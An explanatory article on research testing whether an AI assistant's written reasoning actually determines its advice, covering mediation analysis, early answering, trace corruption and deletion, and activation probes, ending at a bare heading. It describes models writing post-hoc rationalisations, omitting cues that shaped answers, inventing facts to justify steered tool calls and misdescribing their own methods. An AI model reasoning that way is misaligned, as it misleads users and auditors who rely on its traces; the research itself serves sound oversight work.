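# Testing whether an AI assistant's deliberation determines its advice

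## What does it mean to test whether deliberation determines advice?

Many AI assistants write out their reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. On a geometry problem, the trace contains calculations. When a user asks for advice about what to do, and several answers are defensible but none is the correct one, the trace usually contains deliberation, which is text that weighs considerations for and against the options. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the trace by keeping the question the same, changing the trace, and checking whether the answer changes. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, so they need to be adapted to test advice.

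Suppose a nurse with a permanent job asks an assistant whether to accept a partnership in a friend's clinic. Her savings cover eight months, and her mother needs care two days a week. In its reasoning trace, the assistant spends a page going back and forth between her savings, her mother's care, the risk to the friendship and the autonomy she would gain. It then advises her to negotiate a trial period. This reasoning may have produced the advice, but a model could write the same page even if its advice never depended on it, and the nurse cannot tell the difference by reading.

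### Why the order of writing proves little

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one and adds it to the text. Repeating this process produces both the trace and the advice. Some models write a trace because the prompt asks them to think step by step. Newer reasoning models write one because of their training, usually in a marked-off section before the reply.

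A trace can affect the advice because each token the model writes becomes input for every later one. If the model has written that eight months of savings is a thin cushion, that sentence is among its inputs when it writes the recommendation. But the nurse's original message is also an input, and the model can draw on either. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced many of the standard tests, points out that reasoning coming before the answer "does not imply" that it caused the answer. In the paper's experiments the reasoning always came first, and on some tasks removing it hardly changed the model's answers.

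### Two routes from question to answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish two ways a question can affect the answer: through the trace (the mediated path) or without passing through it (the direct path). They illustrate the direct path with a question that contains a misleading hint. The answer changes to match the hint, while the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

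In the nurse's case, the direct path might be a learned habit. "Try it before you commit" is common career advice on the internet, so a model could go from "permanent job, risky offer" to "trial period" whatever the trace contained. On the mediated path, the trace's conclusions about the savings and the mother's care push the output towards a trial. Both paths can operate in one answer, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributes.

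Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, gives a way to measure that. Write *x* for the original question and *c* for the trace the model writes for it. Now change the question slightly, to *x′*, and let the model write a new trace, *c′*. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of some particular answer when the model has question *x* and trace *c* in front of it. Then:

direct effect = *p*(*x′*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

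indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c′*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect pairs the new question with the old trace, so any movement must have bypassed the trace. The indirect effect pairs the old question with the new trace, so any movement must have come through it. (The two need not add up to the total change, since question and trace can reinforce or duplicate each other.)

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied this analysis to twelve models, measuring lost accuracy instead of probability. One of its questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Giving a model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning shows how much the reasoning can change the answer. For GPT-4, the indirect effect was 40 points and the direct effect about 22 on a set of commonsense questions, but 29 and 48 points respectively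 on a set of questions about cause and effect. The same model can therefore rely more on its trace for one kind of question and more on the question itself for another, which is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics or trivia apply to a career decision.

### Influence without faithfulness, and the reverse

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer, while causal influence is how much the output changes when the trace is different. The two are easy to confuse, and researchers do not consistently separate the terms. Paul and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps, which is closer to influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count causal dependence as one of four conditions for a faithful trace.

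Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured a reasoning trace's faithfulness separately from its influence on the answer, and found each without the other. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and kept the cases where the model switched to that option. They counted a trace as faithful about the cue if it acknowledged using it, and measured influence by feeding the trace back to the model one step at a time and tracking the probability of the final answer. In a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, traces that never acknowledged the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer as they went on. In a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, traces on hard science questions did acknowledge the cue, but they had little influence because the probability was already high at the start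 and stayed roughly flat.

The same two cases could arise with the nurse's trace. Suppose she mentioned in passing that her brother thinks the idea is mad. The remark makes the model's paragraph on savings more pessimistic, and that paragraph shifts the answer towards a trial period, but the brother never appears in the trace. The trace influences the answer but isn't faithful, because it leaves out the remark that shaped it. Alternatively, the trace might open by stating that a trial period is the stock recommendation for offers like this, and the model would have recommended one even without the trace. The trace would then accurately describe how the model reached its answer but have no influence on it.

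Checking whether a trace acknowledges a cue is a narrow test of faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to drawing broad conclusions from it. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it can omit one factor without misdescribing the rest. They ran the mediation analysis on traces that did not mention a planted hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models and on all three question sets, so these traces carried part of the hint's influence. However, their automatic judge caught only 31% of mentions, so some of these traces may have mentioned the hint.

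In other cases, a model's explanation is inaccurate as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

### When the conclusion comes first

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion can no longer change. It is the main alternative to the explanation that deliberation produced the advice. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful, since it may still correctly describe how the model reached its conclusion. There is less reason to expect that it will.

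Some evidence for post-hoc reasoning comes from models' internal activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of five small models. Each probe used only the state just before the trace began to predict the yes-or-no answer that followed it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.993 on judgements of whether a social interaction is acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. When the researchers pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer, the answer often flipped, and the trace sometimes included false premises that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

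Social acceptability is the closest of these tasks to advice, so its result is discouraging. But the task involved yes-or-no verdicts on brief descriptions, and the traces barely improved accuracy. The trace might matter more for a question with several competing considerations and no fixed list of answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly need recall, the final answer was readable from the activations long before the trace indicated one. On graduate-level science questions, the internal answer formed more gradually, and in DeepSeek-R1 it formed at about the same pace as the answer in the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision whether to call an external tool and found that it was sometimes readable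 before the first token of reasoning.

Probe results can also mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a small model just before its trace named a wrong candidate for the first time. The probe recovered that upcoming name 97% of the time but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, which is close to chance. So an "answer" found mid-trace may only be the next word. With a different model, task and probe, however, the final answer was easier to recover than the upcoming name, and they could not explain why. This worry seems weaker for Cox and colleagues, who probed before the trace started and then changed answers by intervening on what they found.

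### Changing the trace instead of the question

Probes need access to a model's internals. The tests at issue here work on the text:

- Early answering cuts the trace off at some point and makes the model answer from what is left.
- Corruption puts a mistake into a step of the trace.
- Paraphrase rewords the trace and keeps its content.
- Filler-token tests put meaningless text, such as a row of dots, where the trace would stand.

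In all of them, the question stays the same. Hint tests, like the ones with the Stanford professor, instead change the question by adding a hint, let the model write its own trace, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. This measures whether a model reports an influence, but does not by itself show whether the trace carried that influence to the answer.

Editing a trace is possible because a model continues from whatever text it receives. Alona Fyshe explains in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an introduction for general readers, that a restarted model cannot distinguish an altered trace from its own. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the same instruction, to leave Lincoln out of a list, in either the user's message or the trace. The model treated the instruction as the user's wish when it was in the message,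 but when it was in the trace, the model continued in the first person as if the idea had been its own. Inserting such reasons into traces removed Einstein and other entries that would almost always appear from most lists of "greatest" or "most famous" things. When the researchers asked why, the models usually gave an unrelated reason.

That experiment shows that a trace can influence the answer to a question with no single correct answer. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary traces do so, because the inserted sentence nearly dictated the answer. Cox and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Swapping in a misleading trace flipped more than half of every model's answers to questions about anachronisms, although the models hardly needed a trace to answer those questions. A trace may therefore be able to overturn an answer that it played no part in producing.

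### Why it matters to the nurse and to an auditor

The nurse can't check advice the way she could check the perimeter of a triangle, so she has to judge it mostly by the deliberation.

The trace keeps part of its value even if it is post-hoc. The point about eight months of savings is good or bad regardless of how the model came to write it, and she can think it over for herself. But she will probably also read the space given to her mother's care as a sign of how much it counted. If she notices a mistake, such as a line that puts her savings at eighteen months, she will want to know whether it affected the advice. On the mediated path it may well have, and she should ask again, but on the direct path the mistake has no bearing on the advice. A trace persuades people whether or not it reflects how the model reached its output, a general problem that Barez and colleagues call misplaced trust.

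An auditor might read thousands of traces to find out whether the assistant steers people with caring duties towards the safer option, or backs whatever the user seems to want. Such a bias might show up in the traces if the advice depends on them. If the advice mostly doesn't, she could approve reasonable-looking traces and miss the bias. Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which legal reasoning looks sound but masks a bias from the training data. They also estimate that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rested a central claim on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35. These numbers are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

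Unlike the nurse, the auditor, with enough access to the model, can take the nurse's question, rewrite the paragraph about the mother's care, restart the assistant from that point, and see whether it still recommends a trial period.

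## What does cutting the deliberation short show?

The simplest change an auditor can make to a reasoning trace is to delete the end of it. In early answering, she cuts the same trace at many points, has the assistant answer from each shortened version, and compares the answers. If the assistant recommends a trial period to the nurse after one sentence of deliberation and still recommends it after the full page, it did not need the rest of the page to reach that recommendation.

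### How the test works

Lanham and colleagues ran the test on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose eight sets of multiple-choice questions where they expected reasoning to help, and had the model write 100 different traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

They cut each trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and gave the model each shortened version, asking for the single most likely answer. The match rate at a given cut is the share of traces whose shortened version leads to the same answer as the full one.

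Plotting the match rate against the fraction of the trace that remains gives a curve, which always ends at 1 because the full trace matches itself. The area over the curve is the area between it and a horizontal line at 1. Suppose the match rates are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the trace in place. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is the sum of four strips:

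0.25 × (0.75 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 1.00) = 0.8875

The area over the curve is therefore 1 − 0.8875, or about 0.11. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for traces of each length and averaged the results, weighted by how common each length was.

A score of 0 means that every cut, including the one that leaves nothing, gives the same answer as the full trace. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model can match the full-trace answer by luck. With five options, a model that guessed at random until the last of four sentences would have match rates of 0.2 at the first four points and 1 at the end, for a score of 0.7. Scores from question sets with different numbers of options are therefore only roughly comparable.

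### Results on the original eight tasks

| Question set | Content | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
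| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the three science sets at the bottom, having a trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the trace. Some of that late jump may come from the model repeating the conclusion it had already written, since Lanham and colleagues note that the final sentences almost always state the answer.

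How much a trace influences answers is only weakly linked to how much it improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest area over the curve, although the trace improved accuracy by only one point. This can happen if the trace turns about as many right answers into wrong ones as the reverse. On HellaSwag the trace lowered accuracy, yet it influenced the answers about as much as on MMLU. A trace can causally influence answers without improving them, and early answering measures that influence separately from accuracy. This makes the method useful for advice, which has no accuracy to measure.

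### Do models lean on the trace when they are weaker without it?

For models of other sizes, Lanham and colleagues compared only the answers given with no trace and with a full trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six of them, the 13-billion model changed its answer most often of all the sizes, probably because the smallest models were not good enough to make use of a trace. The researchers then gave the models sums of two to 16 numbers to control the difficulty. Larger models changed their answers less often on the same sums, and models of a given size changed their answers less often on easier sums.

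The obvious explanation is that a model relies little on its trace when it can already answer the question. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this by changing the language instead of the model. They gave four small models the same questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less training text. Half of the question sets depended on knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half on reasoning, mostly mathematics. If models rely on the trace when they can't recall the answer, they should rely on it more for knowledge questions in languages with less training text. Their reliance should not rise much for mathematics, which they have to work out in any language.

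The clearest support comes from corrupting the trace by swapping one word for its opposite. On knowledge questions, the swap changed the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues also looked at questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. On knowledge questions, the swap changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English nine times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

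Early answering did not fit the pattern. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of each trace, the rise on knowledge questions was not statistically significant. On reasoning questions the trend reversed, and answers depended more on the missing text in languages with more training data. Differences in trace length did not explain this. The results also call for caution because the models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and because Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the spread in available text. The hypothesis seems plausible, but the early answering results are the weakest evidence for it.

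The study also gives auditors reason not to assume that an answer depended on the trace just because the model seems unsure of it. When traces were corrupted on knowledge questions, the models relied on them much more in languages in which they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and reliance). But within any one language, less confident answers relied on the trace no more than confident ones did.

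It is unclear how much the trace would matter for the nurse's question. A model could treat "permanent job or risky partnership?" much like a knowledge question and recall a stock answer. It is less likely to have a stock answer for her particular mix of savings, friendship and caring duties. A reasonable guess is that the trace matters more for unusual combinations, but none of these experiments tested that.

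### Longer traces in reasoning models

Current reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, which leaves much more room for the answer to settle early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

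The 32% is an average over different tasks. When the model had to choose one tool from a list, the answer almost never changed, while on multiple-choice questions it changed in about half the cases. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, each trace also contained about three brief flips, in which the forced answer changed and then reverted within three sentences. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise and count a change only if the new answer lasts for several consecutive sentences. An auditor who made a single cut halfway through could easily hit one of these flips and mistake it for a lasting change.

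In one of their tasks, the model wrote a search query, which is free text and so more like advice than the outputs of the other tasks. The researchers converted each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two queries as the same if their lists were similar enough. The number of changes therefore depends partly on the similarity threshold they chose.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final one, and it classes these tokens as redundant. But because the count starts at the first match, it includes cases where the model had the eventual answer, abandoned it and came back to it. Datta and colleagues count from the last change, which is a safer way to find when the answer stopped changing.

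*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found the opposite. Among trials where the model eventually reached the correct answer, it gave that answer in under 5% when stopped after the first step of its trace. A figure that low would hardly be possible on ARC Easy, where Lanham and colleagues' model got 96% right with no trace. How early the answer settles depends heavily on the questions, so a percentage from one set is a poor guide to another.

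### Comparing the forced answer with the text

An early answer is more troubling if the trace still reads as undecided at that point. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace: a probe on its internal activations, a forced answer, and a second language model that read only the text. They told the second model not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the trace did not yet favour an option.

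They then took the absolute difference between how quickly the reader's accuracy rose over the trace and how quickly the probe's or the forced answers' did. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the rate the model was reaching it. For DeepSeek-R1 on easy recall questions, the difference was 0.417 with the probe and 0.505 with forced answers, because the probe and the forced answers both started out accurate and the reader caught up later. On graduate-level science questions, the differences were 0.012 and 0.010. GPT-OSS 120B showed a smaller contrast, with probe differences of 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

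In one of the easy cases, about a historical term, the probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In another, about the Python programming language, the model at first favoured the answer that fits an older version. At step 38 it wrote that the versions differed, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

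Passages where a model backtracks or reconsiders, like the one at step 38, were about half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout. Such a passage is therefore some evidence that the question was still open, but it is poor evidence of when the answer changed, because Boppana and colleagues found that these passages did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

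Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison in nine open models on seven question sets. At each step, they checked whether the model's internal layers already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the text continued while the internal reading hardly changed. Cutting traces at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at random, which suggests that much of the later text was unnecessary for the answer. They also report that the model's internal answer never changed during these steps, but this is weaker evidence because they identified the steps by their nearly constant reading.

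Li and colleagues found that the mismatch between the text and the internal reading tended to be larger where the trace improved accuracy more. Much of this correlation comes from one set of planning problems, but it still suggests that a useful trace may not be a good record of when the model settled on its answer.

### Decisions that precede the trace

In the tool-calling experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B could either use a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. This choice of action is somewhat like advice, although the test questions have correct answers. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning began predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 (chance is 0.5) in all four combinations of model and question set. The score dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end.

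To find out whether this early signal affected the decision, the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. They report that this flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and question set. Pushing in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under a strong push, it instead reasoned in its trace that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models judged Qwen3-4B's flips towards a tool call and agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those, the trace contained invented facts or intentions that justified the call.

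This looks like a decision followed by a rationalisation, but the trace may have contributed. On one question set, the strongest push towards a tool call flipped 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning switched off and 62% with it on. Writing out a justification may have helped the push change the decision. But the researchers applied the push throughout, so a longer output may just have given it more tokens to act on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

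The probe's reading before the trace matched its reading at the end a little over 80% of the time, so the apparent decision changed during the trace in up to a fifth of cases. Cox and colleagues had flipped many answers in ordinary models by a similar method, but few flipped when they repeated the steering in a reasoning model.

### What an unchanged answer leaves open

If the answer is the same with and without the rest of the trace, the model did not need that text to reach it, though the text could still have affected it. When Cox and colleagues replaced whole traces with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on one of those tasks, as described earlier, a misleading trace flipped more than half of the answers.

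The later text may also be a check on a first leaning. In the Python example, the check found a problem and the answer changed, so early answering would detect the change. Had the model's first answer been right, the check would have found nothing, and the answer would have been the same wherever the trace was cut. The assistant might likewise lean towards a trial period from the start and then work out whether the nurse's eight months of savings would cover one. If they do, the advice stays the same, but with two months of savings the same check might have reversed it. Shortening the trace for a single version of the question can't distinguish a check that confirms the first leaning from padding.

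Studies that stop the reasoning early to save computation show roughly how often the later text matters. Datta and colleagues stopped it once the answer seemed stable, which saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions when the probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text was therefore usually unnecessary on these questions, though some of the lost accuracy probably came from checks the model didn't get to make.

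A forced answer may also not be the one the model was leaning towards. Reasoning models rarely stop in the middle of a thought, so the inserted ending puts them in an unusual situation. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the trace, even though the model had written more of its reasoning by then. They suggest that the model was giving whatever answer fitted the calculation it was in the middle of. If someone interrupted the assistant halfway through a paragraph on the risks to the nurse's friendship, it might tell her to turn the offer down, even if it would have returned to suggesting a trial period in the next paragraph.

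## What does corrupting or deleting steps show?

Early answering can show when an answer stops changing, but not which sentences the answer depended on. An auditor can test a single sentence by putting a mistake in it or deleting it. If the assistant wrote in its trace that the nurse's savings would last eight months, the auditor can change "eight" to "eighteen" and see whether the assistant still recommends a trial period.

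### Adding a mistake

Lanham and colleagues ran this test on the traces they had used for early answering. It works as follows:

1. The researchers pick one sentence in a trace.
2. A second language model rewrites that sentence with a mistake in it.
3. The researchers keep everything before the sentence, insert the mistaken version, and discard the rest.
4. The original model writes the remainder of the trace from there.
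5. It gives a final answer, which the researchers compare with the answer from the unaltered trace.

By their estimate, at least 80% of the mistakes were plausible. In one example, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of the whole population has at least four. The original trace multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly chose 7.2%. The altered trace said 20% instead of 24%. The model carried on from there, worked out that 20% of 30% is 6%, and chose 4.67%, because 6% was not among the options. (Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the option closest to its wrong result, but here 7.2% was slightly closer.)

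They scored the test by area over the curve, as before, where 0 means the answer never changed. Scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, with 0.31 on LogiQA and between 0.11 and 0.23 on the other five sets. The sets ranked in almost the same order as in the early answering test, which makes it less likely that either ranking is an artifact of the method used.

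All eight scores were higher than in early answering, but the mistakes may not be the only cause. The model wrote a new continuation of each trace, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a new continuation sometimes reaches a different answer even when the text before it contains no mistake.

### When the model repairs the mistake

If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistaken sentence, or it may have found the mistake and fixed it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked at what a model writes after a mistake. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, sums of two three-digit numbers, altered one digit in its working, and let it continue. They then labelled 60 continuations by hand:

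- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it.
- In 3.3%, it carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer.
- In 10%, it added a strange step that cancelled the mistake, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.
- In 13.3%, it kept reasoning with the mistake and then gave the correct sum anyway.

Comparing only final answers would detect just the 3.3%. It would count the corrections as cases where the altered step had no effect, although the model plainly responded to it. Kang and colleagues therefore object to judging the test by the final answer alone. They also warn against reading too much into the corrections, because the model may have already computed the right sum internally and detected that the trace no longer led to it.

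A mistake can also change how much the model relies on the trace. A language model's attention patterns govern how much it draws on each earlier token. At one step of the addition, the model wrote the number implied by the altered digit in 21.1% of cases. When the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded from sums without mistakes, this rose to 73.3%. Patterns recorded from other altered sums gave 14.7%, so forcing alone does not explain the rise. The model seems to rely less on this step when it contains a mistake than when it is correct. A corruption test can therefore underestimate how much a sentence mattered in the original trace, although this evidence comes mainly from one step of a simple task.

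The nurse wrote in her message that she has eight months of savings. If the altered trace has eighteen, the assistant can compare the two and correct the trace. An altered judgement, such as a claim that the friendship would easily survive a failed business, would be harder to correct because nothing in her message contradicts it.

### Deleting one step at a time

Deletion avoids the need to invent a mistake. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a preprint, applied it to 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and solving school mathematics problems. They told each model to reason in steps, split its response into sentences, and calculated two measures:

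- Step necessity is the share of steps whose removal, one at a time, changes the answer.
- Step sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that step and the question.

They combine the two into one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a response has six steps. Two of them each change the answer when deleted, and one step alone is enough to recover the answer. Necessity is 2/6, sufficiency is 1/6, and the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or about 0.28.

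High sufficiency is weak evidence that the steps matter, because the model is also given the question each time. GPT-5.4 answered "negative" from any single step of its reasoning about a review that calls a film "very, very slow", but it could probably have done so from the review alone.

The interpretation also depends on which text the researchers edited. Some of the models, including o4-mini, reason in text that their developers do not release in full. Basu and Chakraborty used the responses that the developers' systems returned, so for these models they apparently deleted sentences from the visible explanation and left the hidden trace intact. These models could also do more hidden reasoning before answering each test prompt. Their results therefore show how they use an explanation they are given, but provide little evidence about the reasoning that first produced the answer.

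| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

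### Three patterns, and some doubts about them

Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much accuracy each model gained from reasoning in steps. They sorted 22 combinations of model and task by whether this gain was above 20 percentage points and whether necessity was above 20%, and found three patterns:

- Steps matter. Reasoning improves accuracy and deleting a step often changes the answer, as with MiniMax-M2.5 on film reviews (a gain of 69 points and 37% necessity).
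- Steps help but are interchangeable. Reasoning improves accuracy but deleting any one step rarely changes the answer, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics (55 points and 4%).
- Steps are ornamental. Reasoning adds little accuracy and deleting a step rarely changes the answer, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews (a loss of one point and 11%).

In every combination where the steps mattered, they also improved accuracy. The paper presents this as support for its scheme, on the grounds that steps that matter must help. But Lanham and colleagues found that traces on LogiQA often changed the answer while raising accuracy by only one point.

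Some of the high necessity figures are hard to believe. The film-review task has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini's sufficiency was only 1.6%. Most likely, the software often failed to find an answer in the model's reply and counted this as a mismatch, which would also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty found and fixed a similar fault on a news-sorting task, where a program that misread the replies had put Claude Opus's necessity at 73%. The corrected figure was 3.5%.

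The accuracy gains have the same problem. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on film reviews under three differently worded prompts, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0 to 1%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that these models cannot function without reasoning. But even random guessing would score about 50%, so it seems more likely that the software failed to parse their answers.

The paper's main conclusion is that steps matter in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Basu and Chakraborty base this partly on Grok-4's reasoning mode, which had low necessity on film reviews, supposedly because it lacked this training. But they inferred this from the model's behaviour, so the argument is circular.

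The low necessity figures are more credible, since unread answers would have raised them. In several widely used models, deleting one sentence of an explanation rarely changed the answer. The explanation could have had no effect on the answer, but there are other possible reasons for this result.

### Redundant steps

Suppose the nurse's trace contains two good reasons for a trial period: her savings are thin, and her mother's care leaves her little time to rescue a struggling business. Suppose also that either reason alone would be enough for the assistant to recommend the trial. If the auditor deletes only one reason, the other still supports the recommendation and the advice doesn't change, so step necessity is zero. If the auditor deletes both, the advice changes. Deleting the reasons one at a time would never show that the advice depended entirely on the two together.

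Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection and reject it. They reason that if a trace contains *k* independent routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, then deleting a step can disrupt at most one route in *k*:

necessity ≤ 1/*k*, and so *k* ≤ 1/necessity

GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, or 0.001, which gives a maximum of 1,000 routes (*k* ≤ 1,000). As the nurse's example shows, two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero. The paper treats this maximum as a minimum and says that the model would need at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd.

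Redundancy may also explain why reasoning helps even though its steps seem interchangeable. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on mathematics from reasoning, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only 4% of the time. The paper concludes that the structure of the reasoning helps and its content doesn't. Another explanation is that the result at the end of one line of a calculation often reappears at the start of the next, so deleting either line leaves the number in place.

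One way to check is to delete steps in groups, starting with all the sentences that make the same point and ending with the whole trace. If the advice changes only when every mention of her savings is gone, the savings mattered and the trace was repetitive. But her original message still mentions her savings, and an assistant that continues writing after the deletion may bring them up again.

### Where in the trace a mistake matters

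Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether mistakes matter more at some points in the trace than at others. They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic puzzles with invented words, and school mathematics. They altered one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it.

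Instead of waiting for the answer to flip, they measured the model's margin, which is how far its internal score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. The effect of a mistake is the percentage of the margin that it removes:

effect = 100 × (margin with original trace − margin with mistake) / |margin with original trace|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the correct answer was ahead to begin with, an effect above 100 means a wrong answer has overtaken it. A negative effect means the model became more confident in the correct answer. This measure can detect an influence too small to change the answer.

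On mathematics, the average effect was about 96 in two of the models and 61 in Gemma-2-9B. On the logic puzzles, Gemma's average was −52, meaning that mistakes made it more confident in the correct answer. It got 99% of these puzzles right. Ye and colleagues report that the effect generally peaked 70 to 85% of the way through the trace, and that later steps contributed little or did harm. They call the peak the reasoning horizon and suggest that the text after it could be cut.

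The evidence for a general horizon is weak. The paper defines the horizon as the point where the effect is largest, so every set of traces has one. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models peaked at the very last step, which leaves no later steps to cut. For mathematics, the number of steps is six in the paper's text but eight in a table, so a peak at step five would fall either 83% or 63% of the way through.

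Deleting everything after the mistake also makes the results hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a weak effect could mean either that the step did not matter or that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer. A strong effect is ambiguous too, because the mistake is always the last thing the model reads before it answers. If the trace ends with "= 32", the model may just be copying 32.

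### The verdict line

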